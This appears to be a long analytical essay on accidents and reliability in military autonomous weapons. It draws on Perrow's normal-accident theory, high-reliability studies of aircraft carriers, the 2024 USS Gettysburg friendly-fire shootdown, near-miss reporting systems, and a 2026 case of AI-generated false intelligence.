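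Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with drones, and each programs its force to answer an approach by sending 1.2 drones for every one it sees. In simulations, each side assumes that the other will be more cautious and send only 0.8. Each full exchange then multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so an incident that begins with ten drones shrinks to about seven after ten exchanges, and both forces pass their tests. When the forces actually meet, the multiplier is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, and ten drones become about 383 after ten exchanges, which take less than a minute if each lasts five seconds.

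Perrow's definition doesn't quite fit this case, because it requires several failures to interact, and both programs did what their designers intended. But the result has the features that worried him, since no designer could have foreseen it and the people in charge have very little time to stop it.

Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast. War has no referee who can do this, so Scharre concludes that armed forces must build in their own limits. In the example, a limit on one side would be enough. If one country's software never sent more than 30 drones without a person's approval, the other's would answer with no more than 36. The cautious country would be slightly outnumbered while its officers decided what to do, and a commander who expected a real attack might not accept that.

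### Is a provoked failure an accident?

The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as UNIDIR quotes it, lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. UNIDIR's paper defines an accident as a failure that results in unintended harm to people. If an enemy tricks a battery into shooting down a friendly aircraft, only the enemy, not the battery's crew, intended the harm, so whether this is an accident depends on whose intention counts.

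Perrow's definition gives a more useful answer, because it doesn't depend on what anyone intended. A decoy that draws a missile is a known danger with an expected result, so it is closer to a component failure accident. The case is different if an enemy jams a link to stop drones from receiving orders, and the drones fall back on an old map and attack a newly arrived friendly unit that the map doesn't show. Neither side planned that combination of events, so it is a normal accident even though the enemy's jamming triggered it.

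Perrow claimed that complex, tightly coupled systems fail even when everybody tries to prevent it. If a system fails because skilled people spent months trying to make it fail, the failure is little evidence for or against his claim, so not every successful deception supports the theory.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 14 methods for studying safety and security together, mentions the view that it may not matter whether a fault or an attack caused a disruption. That may be true for the people hurt, but analysts calculate the two risks differently. Analysts of faults usually combine the probabilities of all the routes to a failure, since any of them might occur. Analysts of attacks take only the highest, since an attacker will choose the best route. Suppose a system has one route with a 30 percent chance of leading to failure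 and four with a 5 percent chance each. If the routes are independent, the first method gives about a 43 percent chance of failure and the second gives 30 percent.

| Change to the system | Chance of failure from independent faults | Chance of success for an attacker who picks one route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 30% |
| Halve the four small risks | 37% | 30% |
| Halve the largest risk | 31% | 15% |

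Work on the small risks makes the system safer against chance and no safer against this attacker.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards what happened. On 31 August 2025 an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, reportedly lost satellite navigation near Plovdiv in Bulgaria because of suspected Russian jamming, but public flight-tracking data showed a good signal throughout. In a war, a commander may retaliate for what was only a fault, or may dismiss an attack as a fault and keep using a weapon that the enemy can control.

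### When safety and security pull apart

A security measure can reduce safety. Kolb and colleagues give the standard example of a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. A stop order for drones presents the same problem. If any friendly unit nearby can send one, troops attacked by mistake can save themselves, but an enemy who forges the order can disarm the whole force. If only headquarters can send it, using a secret code, forgery is much harder, but the troops may die while trying to contact headquarters.

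Menon and Vidalis list many such conflicts between the habits of the two professions. The table applies some of them to a drone force.

| Matter | What safety favours | What security favours | Problem for a drone force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Recheck the system after every change | Correct a weakness quickly | The drones fly with either a known hole or untested software |
| Encryption | Use it only where the added complexity is justified | Encrypt all sensitive messages | A drone with the wrong key may miss a warning |
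| Variety | Different designs, so that one fault can't stop them all | Fewer suppliers, and so fewer ways in | Ten software suppliers give an enemy ten companies to break into |
| A compromised part | Keep the whole system working in a reduced way | Isolate or shut down the part | Cutting off a drone in flight may leave nobody in control of it |

Menon and Vidalis stress that the conflicts they list may not arise in every system, and they haven't measured how often any of them causes harm. Safety and security often require the same measures. For example, proving that a drone's radio software can't make a memory error removes both a cause of crashes and a way in for intruders. Menon and Vidalis recommend several layers of protection, so that if one layer favours security over safety, another can compensate. This is sensible, although each new layer can interact with the others, as Perrow warned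 about safety devices in general.

### Do enemies also make forces safer?

Perrow began writing about deliberate attacks late in his career. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he argued that natural disasters, industrial accidents and terrorism all do more harm where people, dangerous materials or economic power are concentrated. A rail car holding 90 tons of chlorine threatens a city whether a tornado, a collision or a bomb breaks it open. He therefore wanted to "shrink the targets", which would limit the damage and make the targets less attractive to attackers. He thought Americans exaggerated the terrorist threat, and he would have recommended the same changes without it.

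Perrow (2011) applied this reasoning to computers in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*. He cited an estimate that 70 percent of cybersecurity incidents are inadvertent, but added that these strike at random, while an adversary can choose targets. Integrated software, in which every part depends on many others, lets errors combine and lets an intruder reach the core. Modular software, built from separate parts with few connections, limits both. He blamed much of the danger on Microsoft's integrated products, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. He also suggested that a software failure might kill 1,000 people or more within perhaps five or ten years, but no such disaster is publicly known from that decade. He thought there had been no disasters up to then because computers ran in millions of different configurations, so an attack on one part of the internet rarely spread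 to the rest.

The threat of attack may be a reason not to treat armed forces as especially prone to normal accidents. A power company can save money by removing spare staff and equipment because it doesn't expect anyone to shell its control room. An army that expects to lose radios, headquarters and satellites has to keep spares, spread its units out and practise working by hand, all of which add slack in Perrow's sense. An enemy also gives a force a reason to pay for variety. Feldman and colleagues recommend using several different AI models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly, so that an enemy who captures one can't assume the others work the same way. They doubt that commercial developers will do this, because the market rewards performance.

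A long war can also remove faults. Anderson argues that complex systems become reliable only after prolonged testing by many different people, and an enemy tests a weapon harder than its maker does. But the improvement may not carry over to a different opponent. Anderson points out that test results from one environment give almost no information about how a program will perform in another.

The argument holds for losses. Spare launchers and dispersed units loosen functional coupling, but they do much less against a false track in a shared picture. A manual fallback helps with false tracks if crews can still judge targets for themselves, but a few operators can't take over hundreds of drones during an attack.

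An enemy can also use jamming to force a whole network into its backup mode at the worst moment, whereas the captain of the McCain chose the backup mode that confused his crew. Crews therefore need to practise in backup mode as often as in normal mode, with unannounced jamming.

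## Aircraft carriers as a model of reliability, and what autonomy does to it

Crews on American aircraft carriers drill constantly, and this is a large part of the case against Perrow's pessimism. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described how young, largely inexperienced crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck and seldom have a serious accident. Their article gave high-reliability research its best-known example.

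### Field research at sea

The three researchers, from the University of California, Berkeley, followed the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise from training off California to the South China Sea. The two ships had four captains during the study. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt. The researchers observed the crews at work and talked to sailors of all ranks. They published their findings in a navy journal, thanked the navy as their host, and said that comparisons with other organizations were far from complete.

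On paper, an aircraft carrier looks badly organized. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew is replaced about every 40 months. Ships of the same class differ, and nobody has written down how all the jobs fit together. The written procedures are mostly a record of past mistakes. One senior officer compared the work to running San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, live bombs scattered around, and a staff of 20-year-olds.

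Rochlin and colleagues concluded that the turnover partly explains the good record. New people keep arriving, so training never stops, and everyone except the most junior sailors is teaching and learning at once. Young officers question the routines and veteran petty officers defend them, so the crew keeps re-examining procedures that a more stable workforce might take for granted. This is plausible, but this way of training requires time at sea. When the navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks were visibly higher.

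### A million settings

The arresting gear provides the best evidence for the crews' cross-checks. A landing jet catches a steel cable with its hook, and four engines below deck control the cables. Sailors must set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the next aircraft. A setting for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out, while one for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck.

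A separate team sets each engine, people at two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. The experienced ones listen for anything that departs from the routine, rather than following every word, and react almost at once when they hear it.

By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which involved about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. By the 3/*n* rule, that record rules out a failure rate above three in a million, and it is far stronger evidence than most weapon tests provide. Experienced crew members remembered six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in 20 years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million. Crews didn't report errors that someone had corrected, so nobody knows how often the cross-checks prevented an accident.

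Authority on the flight deck also differs from the formal hierarchy. Even the most junior sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they don't punish false alarms, and they often praise correct decisions in public. Units plan the next day's flights by arguing with each other, and a senior officer decides only if they can't agree. Most officers can do several jobs besides their own, so they can take over in an emergency.

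### Five principles

In 1999 the organizational researchers Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this and similar research into five principles, which Dietterich summarizes. The table's last column pairs each principle with something Rochlin and colleagues saw on the carriers.

| Principle | What people do | Example on a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every error and near-miss, and treat a quiet period as a reason to look harder | Procedures record past mistakes |
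| Reluctance to simplify | Get several explanations of an event from people with different backgrounds | New officers question what veterans defend |
| Sensitivity to operations | Keep some people aware of the whole situation at all times | Extra people in the combat centre "just watch" |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising and forming new teams | Officers take over each other's jobs |
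| Underspecified structures | Let whoever has the relevant knowledge decide or raise an alarm | Any sailor on deck can stop flights |

The fifth principle is better known by its later name, deference to expertise. The principles and the studies behind them draw on organizations that already had good records.

### What peacetime studies leave out

The main objection to the carrier studies is that they took place in peacetime. The crews could treat safety as a fixed limit and become more efficient within it, because no enemy was forcing them to launch. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that the balance between safety and effectiveness changes in wartime, and that the navy is reluctant to admit a unit isn't ready until the situation is "far into the red zone".

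The researchers also studied only part of the ship's work. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, points out that a carrier's crew must navigate and handle weapons too, and that flight operations may not be typical of the rest. Carriers also depend on their escorts. According to an article in APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, a naval battle group is reliable only if the carrier, its aircraft and the other ships share information openly and let the people who have it decide.

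That article also describes how quickly such habits can fail. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville hit a Japanese ship while surfacing. A sonar operator and a fire control technician (who tracks nearby ships for the weapons system) hadn't questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In December 2024 the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea, fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that was attacking ships. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries the same Aegis combat system as the Vincennes, was in charge of the group's air defence. It shot down one of the Truman's F/A-18s and nearly hit another.

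The group had trained together very little. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. A shortage of supply ships had earlier reduced a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

The equipment had also been failing for weeks. According to Air Force Times, Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been working noticeably worse, and it failed for about three hours on the night of the shootdown. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults, such as displaying out-of-date information. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a navy officer as saying that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults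 in Aegis.

The Truman launched air strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December. The Gettysburg's crew hadn't taken part in the planning, and many of those on watch didn't understand when the jets would return. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

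Several things then went wrong as the jets came back to land. A new shift took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew track and engage targets. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced its radar coverage. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. The operators thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two returning jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the operators mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

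The Gettysburg fired at the first jet at 11:25 p.m. GMT, early on 22 December local time. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), the ship fired at a second jet 92 seconds later. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile narrowly missed. The cruiser was about to fire on a third jet when someone on board yelled "abort".

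Within a minute of the first launch, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had labelled a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the group's admiral, didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

### The missing challenge

The navy released its investigation a year later. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames poor cohesion, too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up about a possible mistake and persisting until someone responds, much as junior sailors do when they stop a launch on the flight deck.

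Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes investigators' finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. That seems a little harsh because he had at most a minute and a half after the first launch, though the long delay in ordering a ceasefire is harder to excuse.

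The captain received most of the blame. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", though they accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They also found that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This overreliance resembles the automation bias of the Patriot crews in 2003.

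Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet. Another recognized its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's software. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act. Eyer wrote before the navy published its report and didn't name his sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings. If they are right, several people knew the jet was friendly, but that information never reached the captain.

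Eyer also says that the navy rushed delivery of the ship's software and didn't tell the crew about serious faults in it. That would support Ding's view that procurement causes such accidents. Perrow's theory better explains how a helicopter landing, a shift change and several separate faults combined within a short time. But the crew had been dealing with the IFF and data-link problems for weeks, so the shootdown doesn't fit Perrow's strict definition of a normal accident very well.

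### Did the model fail?

The Gettysburg is a fair test of high-reliability practices because the navy had tried to introduce them on ships like it. Dietterich, citing Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, says the navy adopted them on Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. The Gettysburg, also an Aegis cruiser, mistook an aircraft for an attacker 36 years after that shootdown.

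A high-reliability researcher could answer that the Truman group had skipped much of the training and so wasn't a high-reliability organization that night. That answer is reasonable, since Rochlin and colleagues had warned about shortened preparation. But if researchers conclude from every accident that the organization wasn't reliable, no accident can count against the theory. It would be more useful to treat reliability as something a group gains through practice and can lose within weeks. Commanders could then measure it before deployment, for example by counting how often people challenge a wrong order in an exercise.

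Two later accidents on the Truman itself are more awkward for the theory, because they involved the carrier's own aircraft handling. On 28 April 2025 the ship turned sharply to avoid a missile, and nobody warned the sailors who were moving a jet in the hangar. The jet's brakes failed and it rolled into the sea. On 6 May the arresting gear failed during a landing and the Truman lost another jet. Task & Purpose reports that sailors had reassembled the gear wrongly that morning, while AP says a pin had been working loose over at least 50 landings. Either way, inspections missed the fault. Investigators blamed fatigue, too few sailors and poor knowledge of the equipment.

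A retired commander told Task & Purpose that a carrier normally loses no more than one aircraft per deployment. The Truman lost three, including the one the Gettysburg shot down. Still, nobody died in these accidents, and flights resumed within hours of the arresting gear failure. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Business Insider calls the Gettysburg shootdown the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea fighting.

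### A condition for using autonomous weapons

According to Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, Scharre suggests that only armed forces that are high-reliability organizations can use autonomous weapons safely. Dietterich extends the argument to all high-risk uses of AI. He thinks people shouldn't use AI where the surrounding organization can't become highly reliable.

His example is face recognition. In 15 trials at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and received 2,451 false alarms, more than ten for each correct match. An organization can cope with that if staff check every alarm carefully. But a police officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check. Many air defence crews are also short of time, with less than two minutes to judge a track.

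Applying this condition would rule out a lot of military automation. The US Navy has run carriers for a century, yet one of its strike groups couldn't maintain these practices after a few days of combat. A new drone force will have less experience and may have no veteran petty officers. But a commander could reply that refusing to automate also leads to deaths if human crews are too slow to stop incoming missiles.

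Dietterich also hopes that AI can make organizations more reliable. He wants systems that monitor their own behaviour, the human team and their surroundings for anomalies. They would identify the limits of their own expertise, pass each problem to the right person, check the team for overconfidence and fading attention, and have the power to halt operations. Halting is a low-risk precaution on a flight deck, where it usually only delays aircraft. During a missile attack it could leave a ship undefended, so the always/never dilemma would apply to a system with this power too.

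### Who notices

Software could detect some problems better than people. Its performance doesn't decline with fatigue, whereas some of the Gettysburg's operators had been on watch for more than nine hours, and it keeps a record of known faults when the shift changes. A simple program could have compared the number of jets the Truman had launched with the number that had landed, and warned the cruiser that some were still in the air. It would have needed a working link to the carrier, though.

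It is hard to write down everything that experienced sailors listen for. In the 1980s the Carl Vinson tried a computer system called ZOG, which could work as intended only if someone entered almost complete knowledge of how the ship operated. Rochlin and colleagues considered that nearly impossible, since probably no single person had that knowledge. Modern software could make this easier by learning much of the routine from recordings of the radio channels. But a program trained on peacetime routine may treat everything in a battle as abnormal, or learn to ignore a critical warning.

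Automation can also remove the people who were "just watching". Rochlin and colleagues counted them as one of the ship's main safeguards, though an efficiency expert might see them as waste. The navy had about 18,000 unfilled positions at sea in late 2025, so it has a strong reason to use software in place of extra crew.

### Who objects

A machine can hold fire, but only on grounds that its designers gave it. Eyer says that the Gettysburg's missile system automatically challenges a target before launch and won't fire at one that sends back a valid encrypted reply. This automatic check failed because some replies never got through the software, which the person who yelled "abort" didn't depend on.

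People also need time to object. The Gettysburg's crew took 92 seconds to fire a second missile. The automatic launcher described earlier, which fires every four seconds, would have used all 16 of its missiles in about a minute. Anyone who noticed the mistake after that would have been too late to stop a launch.

Giving every drone the flight deck sailor's right to stop operations would cause frequent false halts in a large force. Suppose each of 1,000 drones can halt the whole attack, and each raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of missions, independently of the others. False alarms would then halt the attack on 63 percent of missions. Requiring alarms from three drones would reduce that to 8 percent, but if only one drone had a clear view of a school bus, it could no longer stop the others. Each drone could instead be allowed to withhold only its own fire. A false alarm would then not halt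 the whole attack, but the other drones would continue even if the attack was a mistake.

The rule that any sailor on a carrier can halt flight operations works partly because sailors know that nobody will punish them for a false alarm. Designers can apply the same principle to software by accepting some unnecessary refusals when they set its limits. Commanders under attack will want to reduce those refusals and lower the threshold for firing.

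### Who improvises

The crew of the second jet improvised after seeing a missile destroy the aircraft ahead of them. They considered ejecting, but the pilot asked for one more second, switched on the afterburners and saw the motor of the missile chasing them burn out. An autonomous aircraft could also be good at dodging missiles, and would probably react faster. But it would have to recognize that its own side was attacking it, and its designers would have to give it a way to alert the ship.

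The navy is already making a change close to this example. The jet that the Gettysburg shot down was working as a tanker, refuelling other fighters. The MQ-25A Stingray, an uncrewed aircraft built by Boeing, is meant to do the same job. If the ship had shot down a Stingray instead, nobody on board the aircraft would have been in danger. But there would also have been no aircrew to radio for help, so the ship's crew might have taken longer to discover the mistake.

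So far there is little evidence of how such aircraft affect a carrier's working habits. In October 2026 USS Ronald Reagan controlled an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away, according to Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026). This was an important test of the control link, but it did not involve the crowding and noise of a flight deck. An earlier Boeing demonstrator sailed on USS Nimitz during an exercise, according to D'Urso's *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz* (2026). The navy is still preparing for the MQ-25's own first visit to a carrier, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*.

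The MQ-25's next trials will cover precision landing and flying in a carrier's airspace. Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* gives 2029 as the expected date for deliveries from the first production batch. The navy therefore has about three years to decide how a sailor on deck can stop an aircraft that has no pilot to see a hand signal. It could also use the trials to record every corrected error, which the crews of 1987 didn't do. Learning on a tanker is fairly low risk, because it carries fuel and doesn't choose targets. For the same reason, even a perfect record with the MQ-25 would be little evidence of whether a crew could stop an autonomous weapon in time.

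## Learning from near-misses under military secrecy

Recording corrected errors, as the navy could do during the MQ-25 trials, helps only if the records reach people who can act on them. Civil aviation learned this from a crash in 1974. That autumn a United Airlines crew flying into Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an approach clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

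### From near-miss to repair

To learn from a near-miss, people have to notice it, report it, work out the cause, share the finding with others who face the same danger, and change the equipment or the practice. United took most of these steps internally, but the TWA crew gained nothing because the finding was not shared outside the company.

Suppose a near-miss leads to a repair only if five steps succeed, including reporting and sharing, and each step works 80 percent of the time. About 33 of every 100 near-misses then lead to a repair (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If fear of blame cuts the success rate of reporting to 40 percent, and secrecy does the same to sharing, only about eight in 100 do. One hazard can cause many near-misses, which gives an organization more chances to fix it. After five independent near-misses from the same hazard, an organization with the higher rates has an 86 percent chance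 of having fixed it, compared with 35 percent for the secretive one.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to the TWA crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but NASA runs it, because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report their own mistakes and any hazards they have seen. At least two analysts read each report and can phone the sender for details. They then return the part of the form that carries the sender's name and keep no copy. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and publishes a newsletter and a searchable database.

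People also have a selfish reason to report, because the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they tell NASA within ten days. Crimes and accidents aren't covered. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year before the pandemic. Its reports can't be used to measure how often errors happen, since a rise may only mean that more people are willing to report. NASA also has no power to order a repair.

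| Step | NASA's system | Obstacle in armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Crews usually know when a flight has gone wrong | Operators may see only a label, so a lucky escape looks routine |
| Report | Sender stays anonymous and usually avoids a penalty | Admitting a mistake can end a career |
| Analyse | Analysts work for a separate agency | The command that made the mistake may investigate it |
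| Share | Anyone can read the events, without names | Classification keeps them from other units, contractors and allies |
| Change | Regulator and manufacturers receive alerts | Repairs compete with readiness for war |

Autonomous weapons could make reporting easier, because software can log every engagement it breaks off, while people may withhold reports to protect their careers. If 1,000 drones each logged one such event a day, they would produce 365,000 reports a year, more than three times as many as NASA receives. But a log records only what the software detected. If a drone misidentifies a friendly truck as hostile and then breaks off its attack because it is low on fuel, the log shows an ordinary aborted attack.

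### Why nuclear commands learned slowly

High-reliability researchers expect organizations to learn from trial and error. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan found that American nuclear commands often didn't, for several reasons. The causes of an incident were often unclear, so people could choose the explanation that suited them. People argued over credit and blame during investigations. Operators had good reasons not to report their own errors, and secrecy kept information from moving within and between organizations.

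The Cold War false alarms fit this account fairly well. Test data was mistaken for a real attack at Moorestown in 1962 and at NORAD in November 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recorded two more such errors in March 1980, before the separate chip failure that June. The 1962 equipment was different, so repairing it would not have prevented the later errors. A general rule to keep test data away from live warnings might have, but NORAD moved its testing to a separate site only after the later alarms. Sagan found several of his cases only by searching archives some 30 years after the Cuban crisis, so crews at other bases had probably never heard of them.

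Soviet secrecy had a similar effect. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the false alarm of 1983. He later said that rewarding him would have embarrassed the senior officers and scientists responsible for the satellite system. The public heard about the alarm only in the 1990s, after another officer described it in his memoirs. Soviet engineers tried to correct the satellites' fault, so an organization can repair a machine while still discouraging officers from reporting problems.

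### Warnings that become routine

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept departures from what they once considered safe. Her example was the space shuttle. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rubber rings in the booster joints, but from 1981 some boosters came back with damaged rings. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until the loss of Challenger in 1986. Vaughan stressed that the engineers and managers mostly followed their own rules, which makes the process hard to stop by punishing offenders.

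Harmless outcomes are common even when the danger is serious. If one near-miss in 20 turns into an accident, ten in a row will pass without harm about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). People who judge the danger by those ten outcomes will underestimate it.

People had noticed and reported the Patriot's trouble with IFF in many exercises before 2003, but nobody had fixed it. Army officials may have seen it as a familiar weakness of exercises, since nobody dies when a battery "shoots down" a friendly aircraft in one. The evidence doesn't show what they were thinking, and a shortage of money or a slow contract could also explain the delay.

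Official inquiries can stop learning at an earlier step by leaving out part of the cause. Ding searched the navy's report on the Vincennes and found no mention of RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Investigators who ignore the developer are unlikely to ask why the navy and RCA had so little contact with the people who would use the displays. The omission doesn't mean that the navy ignored the equipment altogether, though. When Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report, he recommended more work on the displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe also confirmed publicly in 1992, four years after the shootdown, that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

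### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The best-known near-miss involving military AI became public through the press when Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report had circulated across the American armed forces stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

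An analyst in a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it, and called off the boarding. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued its voyage.

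All of this rests on anonymous sources, and some details are better supported than others. The long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) keep CNN's attributions.

| Detail | Basis in CNN's story |
|---|---|
| American forces planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources |
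| The intelligence was "entirely false" | One source |
| The episode "almost started a war" | One source |
| The ship's real cargo | CNN could not determine it |

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* notes that it isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also not known what made officials look again. That would be the most useful fact for preventing a repeat, because a routine check would be more reassuring than one officer's hunch.

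The claim about a war is one person's opinion, and China might have answered a boarding with only a protest. But the mistake could still have caused a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers, and aircraft had already taken off because of it.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the commanders less well, because they trusted a familiar kind of document and may not have known AI was involved. In June 1980, NORAD's line check used the same format as a real attack warning, so random numbers in it looked like missiles. In 2026, the second use of AI put a chatbot's guess into the format of finished intelligence, which removed the signs that might have made a reader doubt it.

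Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident without seeing the data's origin. That seems right. As a modest remedy, analysts could be required to mark each statement that came from AI and attach the evidence for it, so that the next reader can check it.

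CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that the armed forces have no common guidelines for catching AI targeting mistakes. If so, the earlier errors had not led to a shared safeguard by the spring. TechSpot adds that analysts reportedly face growing pressure to produce reports faster with AI, which leaves less time for checking.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data in the Maven Smart System was the likely cause. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used old intelligence that did not show the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, learned from the disaster and changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.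 When Military Times covered the question of whether a person had verified the target, there was still no official answer.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence about both cases in September. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked for public findings and for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. They also wanted investigators to determine whether other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. Their letter cited public reports as evidence. The senators may have had classified briefings that they couldn't mention, but people outside their committees depended on CNN's sources.

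The letter also asks for standards to ensure that no intelligence product contains an error generated by AI. No standard can ensure that, and a strict one could backfire. If every error breaks the rules, an analyst who finds one in last week's report has a reason to keep quiet.

### A new name for friendly fire

In December 2026, the Pentagon decided to replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", which may make cases harder to compare. Toropin quotes the new term's definition as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". The strike on the school at Minab falls outside this definition, although the school was incorrectly targeted in the ordinary sense of the words. A safety officer looking for earlier cases will have to search for both terms and check which meaning each writer intended.

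The new term also suggests that the mistake lay in choosing the target, which is only the last step of an accident with many causes, such as the Tornado's loss. Investigators who begin with targeting may look mainly at the crew that fired.

Still, this is weak evidence that the Pentagon doesn't want to learn. The phrase "friendly fire" doesn't explain what caused an incident either, and many soldiers dislike it. If Central Command publishes its findings on the F-16's loss, they will show much more than the label does.

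### What secrecy protects

Armed forces have a good reason for secrecy that airlines lack. An enemy who reads in a public report that a ship's IFF displays old data during heavy air traffic learns when to attack. In the earlier invented example, an enemy had a 5 percent chance of discovering a fault and could use it 20 times before anyone corrected it, so the fault led to an average of one provoked wrong shot. Suppose that circulating a report raises the chance of discovery to 20 percent, but warned crews correct the fault after four uses. The average then falls to 0.8. If the report circulates and the correction comes no sooner, the average rises to four, so sharing is worth the risk only when it speeds up the repair.

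Hiding technical details from the enemy is much easier to justify than hiding them from another ship with the same software. The Gettysburg's crew reportedly didn't know about serious faults in theirs. Secrecy can also protect a commander's reputation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is serving that purpose or security. NASA's reporting system keeps the person's identity secret and publishes what happened. A classified inquiry that punishes a captain can expose the person and hide the event, which discourages reporting and keeps other crews from learning from it.

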